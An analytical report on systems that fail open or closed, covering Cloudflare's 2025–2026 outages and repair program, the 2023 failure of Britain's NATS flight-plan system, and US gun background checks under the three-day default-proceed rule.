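When an execute rule runs normally, the software attaches an entry to the rule's result to hold the findings from the second list. Later code goes through all the results and, if a rule's action is "execute", opens the entry and fills in the findings. The kill switch correctly skipped the second list, so the software never created the entry. But the rule's action was still "execute", so the later code tried to open the missing entry and produced an error. The visitor's request then failed, and the visitor saw a blank page instead of the website.

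The mistake had been in the code for many years. Checking that the entry existed before opening it would have prevented the outage.

Cloudflare deployed the change at 08:47 UTC, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back at 09:12. The 25-minute failure affected customers who still used Cloudflare's older proxy, the software that handles each request, together with its standard set of managed firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves.

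The newer proxy did not have this error because it is written in Rust, a programming language whose strict checks prevent this kind of mistake. But the newer proxy had failed a few weeks earlier. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the chief executive's account, traces that outage to a data file used by the company's machine-learning bot detector. The file exceeded a limit of 200 entries, which crashed the newer proxy. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away people. To find both problems, testers would have had to feed the bad file to both proxies and check the scores as well as look for crashes.

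### Trying a stop on everything it can stop

Using a kill switch successfully on one kind of rule is evidence only about that kind. Even if staff had used it 50 times on blocking rules without a failure, they would not have tested it on execute rules. A single test on an execute rule would probably have revealed the error, because on the old proxy the error occurred on every request that reached the disabled rule.

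Testers must therefore try a stop on every type of thing it can stop. Cloudflare mentions four actions in its account (block, log, skip and execute) and was running two versions of its proxy, which makes eight combinations. An automated test could try all of them before each software release.

The test must also check that ordinary requests still reach their websites when the kill switch stops a rule. On December 5 the kill switch did disable the test rules, so a tester who looked only at those rules would have recorded a success.

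Google needed a similar test before its release. Engineers could have added a policy in one isolated region to exercise the new quota checks, first with valid fields and then with blank ones. The blank fields would presumably have crashed Service Control there. Engineers could then have pressed the red button and measured how long it took to work.

A fast stop control is useful in an emergency, but it also spreads its own faults quickly. Google finished rolling out its red button about 40 minutes into the incident, and customers' requests kept failing in the meantime. Cloudflare's kill switch took about a minute to reach the whole network and broke more than a quarter of its traffic. The testing tool Cloudflare was turning off was harmless, so the company could have disabled it in stages and lost only a little time. Instant stops make more sense when a rule is already doing damage, provided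 somebody has tested them on that type of rule.

Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, a commentary from a blog on complex systems, strongly supports kill switches but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity and can fail in new ways. Knight Capital's rollback also caused damage of its own. After the November outage, Prince had promised "more global kill switches for features", and each new switch adds combinations to test.

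### Cloudflare's repair program

On December 19, 2025, Cloudflare announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a program that took priority over all other work. *Code Orange* (2025) notes that both outages began when the company sent a configuration change to data centers in hundreds of cities at once. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers. It had not staged configuration changes, which can affect what the software does just as much.

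The company then built a tool called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it automatically if monitoring detects a problem. The team that owns each service decides in advance how fast to release a change and which measurements count as failure. Snapstone can handle a data file like the one behind the November outage or a control setting like the one behind the December outage. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly. Emergency stops may well be among the exceptions, and they would still need testing on every type of rule.

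Cloudflare also reviewed how each important product handles bad data. Its first choice was for products to fail stale. For example, if the bot detector received another unreadable file, it would keep using the previous one, or let traffic through if it had none.

The third part of the program concerned "break glass" procedures, which give certain people extra permissions for urgent repairs. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems blocked staff from tools they needed, and some internal systems had gone down with the network. In December, reversing the change took a minute but began 21 minutes after staff had declared the incident. Cloudflare did not publish how much of the 21 minutes staff spent on diagnosis and how much on getting access. In November, most customers were also unable to log in to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check for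 bots, which was down.

Before the program, only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's emergency routes, which reached few tools. Cloudflare audited the tools that engineers need to find and fix problems, then built backup routes to 18 key services. Small teams practiced before the drill on April 7, 2026, which involved more than 200 people from across the engineering organization. A new communications team also rehearsed updating customers at regular intervals, such as every 30 minutes, even when there is nothing new to report.

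The drill gave many engineers practice using these routes. Cloudflare did not publish how long the engineers took or which routes failed, so it is harder to judge how much faster a real repair would be. A stricter drill would turn off the normal login system without warning and record how many people reached each of the 18 services within, say, five minutes. It should also have unauthorized people try to get in, because every additional emergency route could help an attacker.

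To keep old mistakes from returning, Cloudflare wrote its engineering rules into a mandatory "Codex" and set up AI systems to check all its code against them. When the AI flags possible violations, people must review the code. One rule bans the programming shortcut that crashed the new proxy in November. The company says these rules would have stopped the code behind both outages before release. This seems plausible, but Cloudflare wrote the rules already knowing what had caused the outages.

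The program was due to finish by the end of March 2026 but ran slightly late, and Cloudflare had announced its completion by May. Before then, the program itself had caused an outage.

### The outage of February 20, 2026

Some customers use Cloudflare's services with their own internet addresses. Cloudflare announces blocks of these addresses, called prefixes, to other networks so that traffic can reach them. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, staff had to do part of the work by hand, which was risky. As part of Code Orange, engineers wrote a cleanup task to automate this work.

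The task was supposed to request a list of the prefixes awaiting deletion and then delete them. Its request included the right filter, "pending_delete", but gave it no value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every customer's prefixes, which the task then began to delete.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. The task worked through the list gradually, which gave staff time to stop it before it withdrew the other three quarters.

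Stopping the task did not bring the prefixes back. Many customers could announce theirs again through Cloudflare's website. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to resend those settings to every machine on the network. In the timeline in Tuber and Trumic's account, the last prefixes returned just over five hours after the first withdrawals, but the text gives a total of six hours and seven minutes.

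Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to manage prefixes, but not the cleanup task acting on its own, and its test data were not realistic enough to expose the fault. A basic test would mark three of 100 prefixes for deletion, run the task and check that the other 97 were still there.

The company was already building a way to restore earlier settings quickly, but had not finished it. After the outage, it planned an automatic circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. The task removed an average of 22 prefixes a minute, so a limit of 50 prefixes would have stopped it in less than three minutes. Like the position limit that Knight needed, a circuit breaker works before anyone understands the fault.

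Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, adds that cleanup is always dangerous because it is hard to be certain that nobody still uses what is being deleted. He also considers it risky to leave old material in place. Repair programs like Code Orange consist largely of such changes. Each one needs the same tests as any other change to the gate, even if it is meant to make the gate safer.

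### Should a broken check let traffic through?

After the June outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it could keep serving requests if one check failed. Failing open is a good policy for quotas. Some customers might use more than their share for a few hours, but that is less harmful than blocking everybody, which disrupted dozens of Google products and many other companies.

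Failing open would be a poor policy for permissions, because a stranger might gain access to a customer's data. Google does not say in its report whether it will treat the two checks differently, but isolating them makes that possible. Failing open could also be dangerous for the safety filter on Google's Gemini AI models. On February 27, 2026, a faulty configuration change overloaded that filter, and Google Cloud reports that customers received errors for almost two hours. Failing open would have kept the models available, but possibly without the filter.

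Cloudflare had to make several such choices on the day of Google's outage. A storage service that many of its products needed went down for about two and a half hours because an outside cloud provider had failed. TechTarget's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare struck by widespread outages* (2025) lists Cloudflare among the companies affected by Google's outage. Cloudflare acknowledges in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) that it had moved to a single outside provider earlier that year and had accepted the higher risk as temporary.

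*Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed by design and refused everyone who tried to log in with a user identity. That is inconvenient, but letting strangers into those applications could be much worse. WARP, the program that connects users' devices to Cloudflare, had an emergency override for disconnecting them, but the override needed the same storage service and failed with it.

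For Turnstile, staff used kill switches so that the outage would not keep visitors out of websites. Bots still had to pass the usual challenge to receive a token, the proof that a visitor has passed. But while the kill switches were on, an attacker could have used the same token more than once. This was a narrower risk than letting everybody through unchecked, and probably reasonable for a few hours.

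The choice is hardest for a firewall during a wave of attacks. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* gives an average of 3.49 million hits an hour on its rules against the React flaw in the days after its disclosure. If attacks were distributed like other traffic, letting the affected 28% through unchecked for 25 minutes on December 5 would have admitted about 400,000 of these requests. Most would have done no harm, because many were only scans, some apparently by security teams, and many websites do not use React. But one successful request could give an attacker lasting control of a server, while the outage ended after 25 minutes.

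Failing stale would have avoided this choice on December 5, because the previous configuration worked and contained all the protective rules. It is less attractive when the newest rule is the one needed, since a firewall that fell back to its rules from a week earlier would have had no rule against the React flaw.

A firewall that fails open also gives attackers a reason to break it. The largest request Cloudflare recorded in the React attacks was 375 megabytes, compared with an average of about three kilobytes. If huge or malformed requests could crash the check and then pass through, attackers would soon send more of them. It may be reasonable to fail open when a configuration file is corrupt but closed when a particular request breaks the check. Testers should try both kinds of failure. Cloudflare also planned to let customers of some services choose whether to fail open or closed, which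 makes sense because a break-in would do more harm at a bank than on a restaurant's website.

Failing closed protects less than it seems to if people can bypass the gate. During the November outage, some customers moved their websites off Cloudflare to keep them available. Most of Cloudflare's traffic was flowing again after about three hours, but Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025) that several well-known sites went without its protection for about eight. Criminals watching a site could see that it had left Cloudflare and start new attacks.

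Turner advised these companies to check whether an intruder had got in during the gap and remained after they returned to Cloudflare. At one company, log volume had grown so much that staff were still trying to separate attacks from noise. If Cloudflare's firewall had failed open but kept recording requests, Cloudflare could have given its customers a list of what to check.

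## The 2023 failure of Britain's flight-plan system

On August 28, 2023, a single flight plan stopped automatic flight-plan processing for most of Britain's airspace for almost six hours. The system belongs to NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, and it applies ordinary coded rules. The Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, commissioned the fullest outside account, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), from a panel of four.

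An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace files a plan giving the route, speed and aircraft type. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, checks the plan, adds waypoints (named positions along the route) and sends it to the countries on the way. In Britain, a message switch passes the plan to a program called FPRSA-R, which finds the part of the route in UK airspace and sends the details to a database that supplies the controllers' screens. Staff manually enter the few plans that FPRSA-R rejects.

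FPRSA-R is a gate for data and doesn't itself forbid any flight. But controllers cannot safely handle many aircraft whose routes they don't know, so when FPRSA-R stops, NATS soon has to limit how many flights take off.

Controllers use these data to keep aircraft apart, so a wrong route on the screen may be more dangerous than a missing one. In a preliminary report a week after the failure, NATS (2023) said that safety-critical software should "always fail safely". If FPRSA-R met an error it could not resolve, it disconnected from the controllers' database and waited for an engineer.

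### Two waypoints called DVL

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol had accepted it and the aircraft was already in the air when FPRSA-R received the plan at 8:32 a.m., four hours before the flight was due in UK airspace.

FPRSA-R had the airline's original route and Eurocontrol's longer list of waypoints. It found the flight's entry point into UK airspace in both, but found the exit point only in Eurocontrol's list, because the airline had named the airway across the English Channel without listing every point along it. Airlines are allowed to do this, and the software handled it by trying the next waypoint after the exit, which was also missing from the airline's route. The one after that was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The DVL in the airline's route was Devils Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville.

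The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. FPRSA-R correctly treated this as impossible, raised a critical error and disconnected itself. The backup system took over, received the same plan, and also raised a critical error and disconnected itself. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds.

NATS had anticipated duplicate names. Its design guide described logic that would have ignored any waypoint before the entry point, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left that logic out of the code, and the acceptance tests did not reveal the omission. NATS considers the failure too rare to have predicted, since it required six conditions at once, a combination that had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans FPRSA-R had processed since 2018.

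That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by the 3/n rule, 15 million plans processed without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to one in 5 million, or one every 20 months at roughly 8,000 plans a day. NATS had also tested a major 2021 version of the software on more than 400,000 plans. Even if these had been a random sample of real traffic, the tests could not have excluded a failure every 16 days.

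The software had also changed since 2018. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the 2018 system in a simulator and fed it the same plan. According to an appendix to the final report by NATS, the old version detected that the result was invalid, sent the plan to staff and kept processing the others. Frequentis Comsoft had rewritten this code in 2021 to accommodate a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check, which NATS had not known existed. NATS still cites 15 million plans, arguing that no such plan arrived before 2021 either. This is a reasonable estimate of how rare the plan was, but only the plans processed since the rewrite are evidence about the software that failed.

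### Why the backup did not help

The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures.

A second identical machine is good protection against hardware faults. Suppose a hardware fault puts each machine out of action for one hour in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both machines are down together for only one hour in a million. But when a software error depends on the input, it stops the second machine whenever it stops the first. A third and fourth identical machine would each have delayed the failure on August 28 by a few seconds.

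One remedy is to run different software on the backup. NATS does this for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but considers it too expensive for flight plans, and neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of another air traffic provider that does it. Different software might well have worked here, because the design guide contained the right logic and a second team of programmers could have included what the first team missed.

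A simpler remedy is to keep the backup from receiving a plan that has just stopped the primary system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the design should have prevented such a plan from reaching the backup.

A tester could have found this weakness without foreseeing the two DVLs, by forcing any critical error in the primary system and watching what the backup did with the same input. Cutting the primary system's power would not have revealed the problem, because the backup would have taken over normally.

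### Sixty plans an hour by hand

With FPRSA-R down, staff at Swanwick, NATS's control center in southern England, typed plans directly into the database. They had seven terminals and could enter about 60 plans an hour, less than a tenth of what FPRSA-R handles (700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak).

The limit was partly due to equipment. All incoming plans came out of a single printer in a different format from usual, so staff had to translate them before typing them in. NATS's center at Prestwick in Scotland had two more terminals, but its staff were not trained to enter complete plans. An exercise with a realistic number of plans would have revealed both problems.

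NATS also had a buffer because the database always holds the next four hours of plans, but in practice it lasted only about two hours. Flights change their speed, height and route, so the stored plans gradually become inaccurate and staff have to correct them by hand. NATS estimates that after about two hours staff can't keep up with the changes, however many hours of plans the database holds. Restrictions must also begin early because many flights take off hours before they reach UK airspace. Not all staff understood this on the day, and some expected to need restrictions only near the end of the four hours.

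The restrictions began at 11 a.m. with a limit of 360 flights an hour, about 75% of expected demand. NATS lowered the limit to 60 at 12:30 p.m., just as the stored plans ran out, and to 30 at 1 p.m. The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighboring regions, because NATS could not hold back aircraft that were already flying or had left from farther away. Staff also exempted 365 flights individually.

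By the backlog formula from the first section, if 800 plans arrive each hour and staff enter 60, an outage of 5.9 hours leaves about 4,400 plans waiting. After the restart, FPRSA-R processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes, or roughly 21,000 plans an hour if 800 were due each hour. At that speed, it would clear the backlog in 13 minutes. The real backlog was probably smaller, because airlines cancelled flights and nobody needed the plans of flights that had already landed.

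The machine's queue was therefore a minor problem, and the lack of manual capacity caused most of the damage. NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80% of FPRSA-R's capacity during the seven busiest months, for £10.75 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a failure of this size every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more typing errors if so many people entered data. The panel agreed that a full manual substitute was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

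### Almost six hours to restart

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:59 a.m. | On-site engineers try to restart the software |
| 9:06 a.m. | They call a specialist, who is on call at home |
| 10:12 a.m. | With remote options exhausted, the specialist agrees to drive to Swanwick |
| 11:47 a.m. | The specialist arrives after delays in traffic |
| 11:53 a.m. | NATS contacts its own design expert, and the specialist begins restarting the hardware, without success |
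| 12:39 p.m. | The design expert calls Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 p.m. | Frequentis Comsoft explains how to isolate the faulty plan |
| 1:26 p.m. | FPRSA-R processes a batch of test plans |
| 2:27 p.m. | Automatic processing resumes |

The restarts failed because the plan was still waiting in the message switch. The switch deletes a plan only after FPRSA-R confirms processing it, so each time the two systems reconnected, the switch resent the plan and FPRSA-R stopped again. Google's Service Control had a similar problem in 2025, when it reread the faulty policy after each restart.

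NATS staff had set up a pause in the switch, but it held back only new messages. They believed that nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for more complicated faults. Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both systems and understood how they interacted, found the solution within about 20 minutes.

Access was also a problem, as it was later at Cloudflare. NATS's central monitoring system could not control FPRSA-R while both machines were in maintenance mode. The specialist guided the on-site engineers by video link, but they were not allowed to carry out the full restart on their own. The specialist was at home because NATS scheduled specialists around planned maintenance, and none was planned for the public holiday, even though it was one of the busiest days of the year for air travel.

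After engineers had isolated the plan, a login problem contributed to a further 26-minute delay. Only one of the two servers held the password database, and the other had started first, so it rejected the specialist's correct password. A drill that began with both servers down could have revealed the problem.

NATS calculates that if the specialist had not had to travel, but each level of support had still been tried in turn, a solution would have been found at 11:23 a.m., still too late to avoid restrictions. Restoring the service took 1 hour and 48 minutes from the call to the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. If NATS had made that call at 8:59 a.m., when the first restart failed, the same work would have finished at 10:47 a.m., shortly before the restrictions took effect. That may be optimistic, because the engineers' earlier checks had helped the manufacturer to eliminate several causes.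 Even so, the possible time saved is a good reason to call the manufacturer after a fixed time instead of waiting until everyone else has failed.

### The week after the restart

NATS began easing the restrictions at 3:24 p.m. and had lifted them all by 6:03 p.m. By then airlines had cancelled many of their evening flights, and the airspace had spare capacity. At 8:30 p.m. Gatwick airport expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20.

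That day, 5,592 flights used UK airspace, compared with a forecast of 7,536. Some of the other flights went around Britain, but NATS thought in its preliminary report that airlines had probably cancelled more than 1,500. Another 575 left late because of the failure.

The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and most other flights were full, so some passengers did not get home until the weekend. If all 300,000 people with cancelled flights had rebooked for the five days from Tuesday to Saturday, airlines would have needed 60,000 spare seats a day at the end of the summer holidays. The real number was lower because some people gave up their trips, but the backlog of passengers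 was still much harder to clear than the backlog of flight plans.

Earlier warning would have helped airlines to prepare. Their first conference call with NATS began more than three hours after the failure, on a system that could not handle the number of callers. Some smaller airports learned of the problem from the news. NATS stopped the calls at 3 p.m., when the airlines' recovery had barely begun. Any recovery test for an automated regulatory gate should include the organizations that depend on it and continue until they are also back to normal.

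### What the review recommended and what has changed

The panel made 34 recommendations, which the UK government divides into 12 for NATS, 11 for the regulator, six for airlines and airports and five for itself. Many concern passengers' rights. The panel asked NATS to review how it checks its suppliers' software, which systems have backups with different software, and whether enough skilled engineers are on site at busy times. It also recommended that the whole industry rehearse major failures regularly. An inquiry into a NATS failure in December 2014 had already criticized the lack of joint planning.

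The panel recommends that the Civil Aviation Authority consider capacity as well as safety when it chooses what to inspect. The authority did not audit FPRSA-R when NATS introduced it or when the manufacturer rewrote it in 2021, because a failure seemed unlikely to endanger aircraft. That judgment was correct, and the 2023 failure caused no known safety incidents. But a regulator that considers only safety has little reason to ask how many flights a manual fallback can support.

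NATS immediately added filters to the message switch to catch similar plans, and on September 19, 2023 it installed a permanent fix that prevents FPRSA-R from searching for an exit before the entry point. It also replaced the conference system, corrected the restart instructions and began preparing joint exercises for engineers and air traffic staff. The filters and the fix deal with one kind of faulty plan. After learning of the 2024 simulator test, the regulator said it would work with NATS to make sure FPRSA-R could also keep running after unforeseen errors.

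By March 2026, 32 of the 34 recommendations were complete or part of normal practice, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026). The other two were waiting for evidence from NATS, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum to CAP 3193* (2026) confirmed on June 19 that they were closed as well. Several recommendations only asked NATS to review something, so closing them did not require the system to pass a test. Stronger evidence would come from sending FPRSA-R, under the load of a busy hour, a plan corrupted in a way its programmers have never seen, and checking that it processes the next plan normally.

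On July 30, 2025, a different NATS system failed at Swanwick. The International Airport Review's *Second major air traffic control technical outage in two years disrupts UK* reported that the outage lasted 20 minutes and that more than 150 flights were cancelled. Topham (2025), in *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*, reported that NATS blamed a radar-related fault and said it had solved the problem by quickly switching to the backup. CAPA's *UK NATS confirms technical issue at Swanwick air traffic control centre* notes that Ryanair's chief operating officer linked the outage to the 2023 failure.

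The 2025 failure provides almost no evidence about the corrections to FPRSA-R, which was not involved. The backup worked this time, and radar is one of the areas where NATS uses different software for its backup. That is encouraging, but an identical backup would also have worked if the fault was in the hardware. The failure shows more clearly how disruptive a brief restriction can be, since even 20 minutes of reduced traffic led airlines to cancel more than 150 flights.

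### Was it right to stop everything?

NATS maintains that stopping was justified. The error had prevented FPRSA-R from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, so it could not pass the plan to staff. It also could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. Skipping a plan might lose a message that later amendments depend on. Maintenance mode set off an alarm, brought in engineers and kept wrong data off the controllers' screens.

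After discussing this with NATS at length, the panel still concluded that the design should have isolated the plan. The simulator test, done after the panel finished its main report, strongly supports that view. The 2018 version had sent the same plan to staff and kept running, so NATS's first objection applies to how the 2021 software was written, not to what was possible.

Isolating the plan would also have taken very little work. At 60 plans an hour, staff could have entered it in about a minute, and they had four hours before the aircraft arrived. Stopping the whole system was risky, because controllers would soon have faced many aircraft with missing or outdated plans. NATS avoided this only by keeping flights on the ground.

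NATS's best argument for stopping after one critical error is that the error may be the first sign of a wider fault, such as damaged memory or a corrupt batch of plans. FPRSA-R could guard against this by setting aside each plan that caused a critical error, alerting staff and continuing, but stopping if, say, three plans failed within ten minutes. On August 28 it would have set aside one plan and kept running. It would also have to hold any later amendments with that plan so that staff received everything in the right order, and a tester should send a few amendments to check that it does.

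## Gun background checks in the United States: when the law lets a sale proceed without an answer

Congress decided what happens when a gun background check in the United States is not finished in time, whereas engineers decided what Britain's flight-plan system would do when it could not process a plan. If a check has produced no answer after three business days, a licensed dealer may usually complete the sale, so the gate fails open for that buyer.

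### How a check runs

The Brady Act of 1993 requires licensed gun dealers to run background checks on their customers, and the FBI built the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) for this purpose. Federal law does not require unlicensed sellers to use it, though many states do.

The dealer submits the buyer's name and descriptive details. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), NICS then searches three national databases for matching records. One holds criminal histories, another is the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), which police also use to look up warrants, and the third is an index kept for gun checks. The search uses ordinary record matching, not AI. If nothing matches, the dealer can receive a "proceed" within minutes. If something does match, an examiner decides whether the record belongs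 to the buyer and whether it bars them from having a gun. If both are true, the check is "denied". If the examiner cannot tell yet, it is "delayed".

Giffords, an advocacy group for stricter gun laws, reports that more than 90% of checks produce an answer within minutes. In the rest, the FBI often has to ask a court or police department how an old arrest ended, so the speed of these checks depends on other organizations' record-keeping and staffing. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the department's late and insufficient replies to the FBI created a risk of wrongful sales.

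### After the third business day

When NICS delays a check, federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun after the third business day unless NICS has sent a denial. The trade calls this a "default proceed". The dealer may also keep waiting. Walmart, for example, sells only to people who have passed the check.

In 2022, Congress lengthened the period for some buyers under 21. NICS must now ask state juvenile-justice and mental-health record offices and local police about these buyers. The FBI gets ten business days from the dealer's first contact to settle the matter, but only if these inquiries turn up a possibly disqualifying record within the first three. By September 2024, the enhanced checks had led to almost 900 denials, according to Giffords. The checks expire on September 30, 2032 unless Congress renews them.

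Several states have chosen a longer wait or no time limit at all. Giffords lists these among others:

| Where | How long a dealer must wait if the check has not cleared |
|---|---|
| Federal rule | Three business days, or up to ten for some buyers under 21 |
| Virginia | Five business days |
| Vermont | Seven business days |
| Delaware | 25 days |
| California | 30 days |
| Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Utah | Until the check clears |

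Oregon's rule is recent. In 2023 the Oregon State Police, who run the state's checks, still said a sale could proceed by default after about three business days without an answer. If they could not decide within 30 minutes, they also had to tell the dealer and estimate when they would finish. Any gate that holds cases could easily provide the same notice and estimate.

### How many checks time out

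NICS processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from 26.8 million in 2024, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*. Giffords, citing the FBI's annual operations report, says 258,608 of the 2025 checks were still open after three business days. That is about 1% of the total. Giffords puts the share at about 4%, probably because it leaves out the many checks that states carry out themselves.

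Of the 258,608 checks, 191,388 (74%) ended without a reported decision or were cancelled. The FBI eventually decided the other 67,220. In at least 2,232 cases it found that a prohibited person already had the gun, and it asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to get it back.

At least 2,232 of the 67,220 late decisions, or one in 30, concerned a buyer who should not have had a gun. The true share is higher because the 2,232 exclude prohibited buyers whose dealers had waited. If the undecided cases led to prohibited sales at the same rate, there would be about 6,400 more. That estimate could be far too high or too low, since some of these buyers cancelled and others may have had records that were hard to find because they were disqualifying.

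Under the first section's formula, if one timed-out case in 30 should be blocked, failing closed does less harm when a wrongly allowed sale is more than 29 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked one. Giffords reports that delayed checks in 2022 were more than four times as likely to involve a prohibited buyer, so the ratio would have to be several times larger for ordinary buyers.

### Charleston, 2015

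In 2015 a man who was not legally allowed to buy a gun tried to buy one from a licensed dealer. Giffords says his history of illegal drug use should have disqualified him. The FBI had not reached a decision when the three business days ended, so the dealer completed the sale. The Center for American Progress (2021), a left-leaning policy institute, attributes the delay to a problem with the buyer's records in NICS. About two months after the sale, he used the gun to murder nine people at a Bible study in the Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina.

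The three-day rule allowed the dealer to complete the sale while the FBI was still investigating, even though the software had found a reason for concern and had not cleared the buyer. NICS could still have passed a test of whether it matched names correctly.

Opponents of the default call it the "Charleston loophole". NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that the name leaves out the follow-up, in which the FBI continues a check for up to 90 days and sends ATF to collect the gun if it finds a disqualifying record. That describes the procedure accurately, but the Charleston murders took place about two months into the 90 days, and the continuing check did not prevent them.

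### Getting the gun back

For this gate, recovery means retrieving the gun. Dealers do not have to report default sales, so when the FBI issues a late denial, it must call the dealer to find out whether the buyer has the gun. If so, the FBI notifies ATF, which reviews the case and passes it to a field office.

The FBI sent ATF 3,139 possible retrievals in 2023. ATF referred 2,128 to its field offices, a number that also includes cases from states that run their own checks. The report does not break down why ATF did not refer the others, but ATF checks whether the sale took place, whether the buyer still has the gun and whether the buyer was prohibited.

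The report does not give the number of guns agents recovered, the time it took or the cost. It also calls the referred cases "firearm retrievals", so the 2,128 are easy to mistake for guns actually recovered. The cost is probably considerable, because agents have to find people legally barred from having a gun and take one from them. If each case took two agent-days, 2,128 cases would occupy about 19 agents for a year.

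Prohibited buyers are rarely prosecuted. In 2023, ATF sent 9,009 denials to its field offices, including those where no sale had taken place. By the end of the year, 14 had led to indictments and five to convictions, though some cases were still recent.

Retrieval also starts late. Giffords cites FBI data on 2,519 default sales to prohibited people, in which the FBI took an average of 25 business days from the dealer's inquiry to reach a decision. A buyer who collected the gun as soon as the law allowed would, on average, have had it for more than four weeks before anyone started looking for it. By then, the buyer may have used it in a shooting, sold it or given it away.

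Some wrongly permitted sales never reach this stage because the FBI deletes the records of their checks. Giffords' *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020) points out that an FBI regulation requires the bureau to destroy the record of an unfinished check within 90 days. Federal law requires deletion only for approved buyers, whose records must be destroyed within 24 hours. Deletion is meant to protect lawful gun owners' privacy, but it also prevents anyone from later working out how many unfinished checks should have been denials.

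Buyers whom the gate wrongly blocks can challenge the denial. The FBI received 22,615 challenges in 2023 and overturned the denial in 28% of them, while 17% were still undecided at the end of the year. The most common reason for overturning a denial, in 27% of successful challenges, was that fingerprints showed the buyer was not the person in the record. Buyers who repeatedly face such mistakes can let the FBI keep information about them in a Voluntary Appeal File, which is meant to prevent further wrongful denials and long delays, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register.

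### Should silence count as permission?

The best argument for the default is that the government should not be able to cancel a right by failing to answer. Buyers can challenge a denial only after they receive one, and without a deadline, an agency could stop lawful sales by hiring too few examiners. The overturned denials make this a practical concern, because they show that some buyers run into trouble only because their name resembles someone else's or a court never updated a file.

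Defenders also say the problem is small. Bearing Arms (2023), a gun-rights site, calls the late denials "statistical noise" and argues that criminals rarely buy from gun stores anyway. The 2,232 retrieval referrals in 2025 do amount to only about one for every 11,000 checks, but that total includes millions of checks the default never affected. The rate is hundreds of times higher among checks that timed out, which are the relevant ones for judging the default.

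Opponents reply that the hardest cases are the most likely to time out, so a fixed deadline lets an unusually dangerous group buy guns. Federal law bars people convicted of misdemeanor violence against a spouse, partner or relative, but not those convicted of the same offense against a stranger. Many court records do not specify the relationship, so someone has to call the court. According to Giffords, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly a third of the denials for domestic-violence misdemeanors from 2006 to 2015 took longer than three business days.

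This is a strong argument for more time, but a weaker one for an unlimited hold. Even if one in ten undecided cases involved a prohibited buyer, three times the minimum rate among late decisions, most of the 191,388 people without a decision in 2025 would be lawful buyers. Holding all their sales indefinitely would permanently bar people from buying a gun because a court file was missing. A moderate extension might also achieve less than it seems to. Delaware allows 25 calendar days, less than the 25 business days the FBI needed on average for its late denials, though many of those denials may have been quicker.

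Two states have narrower rules that seem more promising. In Pennsylvania, a dealer must wait as long as it takes to determine whether a misdemeanor conviction involved domestic violence. Tennessee allows 15 days if the buyer has faced a disqualifying charge and the records do not show how the case ended. Both states give extra time when a check has a known, specific gap. If the buyer were also told about the gap and could ask a judge for a prompt ruling, the agency could no longer block a sale by failing to answer.

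Better data would narrow the dispute, especially on how many default sales take place, how many buyers with unresolved checks were prohibited, how many guns ATF recovers and how soon, and how many of the unrecovered guns turn up in crimes. Nobody seems to count the lawful buyers who give up during a delay, either. A bill introduced in February 2025, summarized in congress.wiki's *Default Proceed Sale Transparency Act*, would supply some of this data. Dealers would have to report each default sale within 24 hours, the FBI would keep the records until it finished the check, and the FBI and ATF would publish yearly counts of sales and recovered guns. The site shows no progress on the bill since its introduction.

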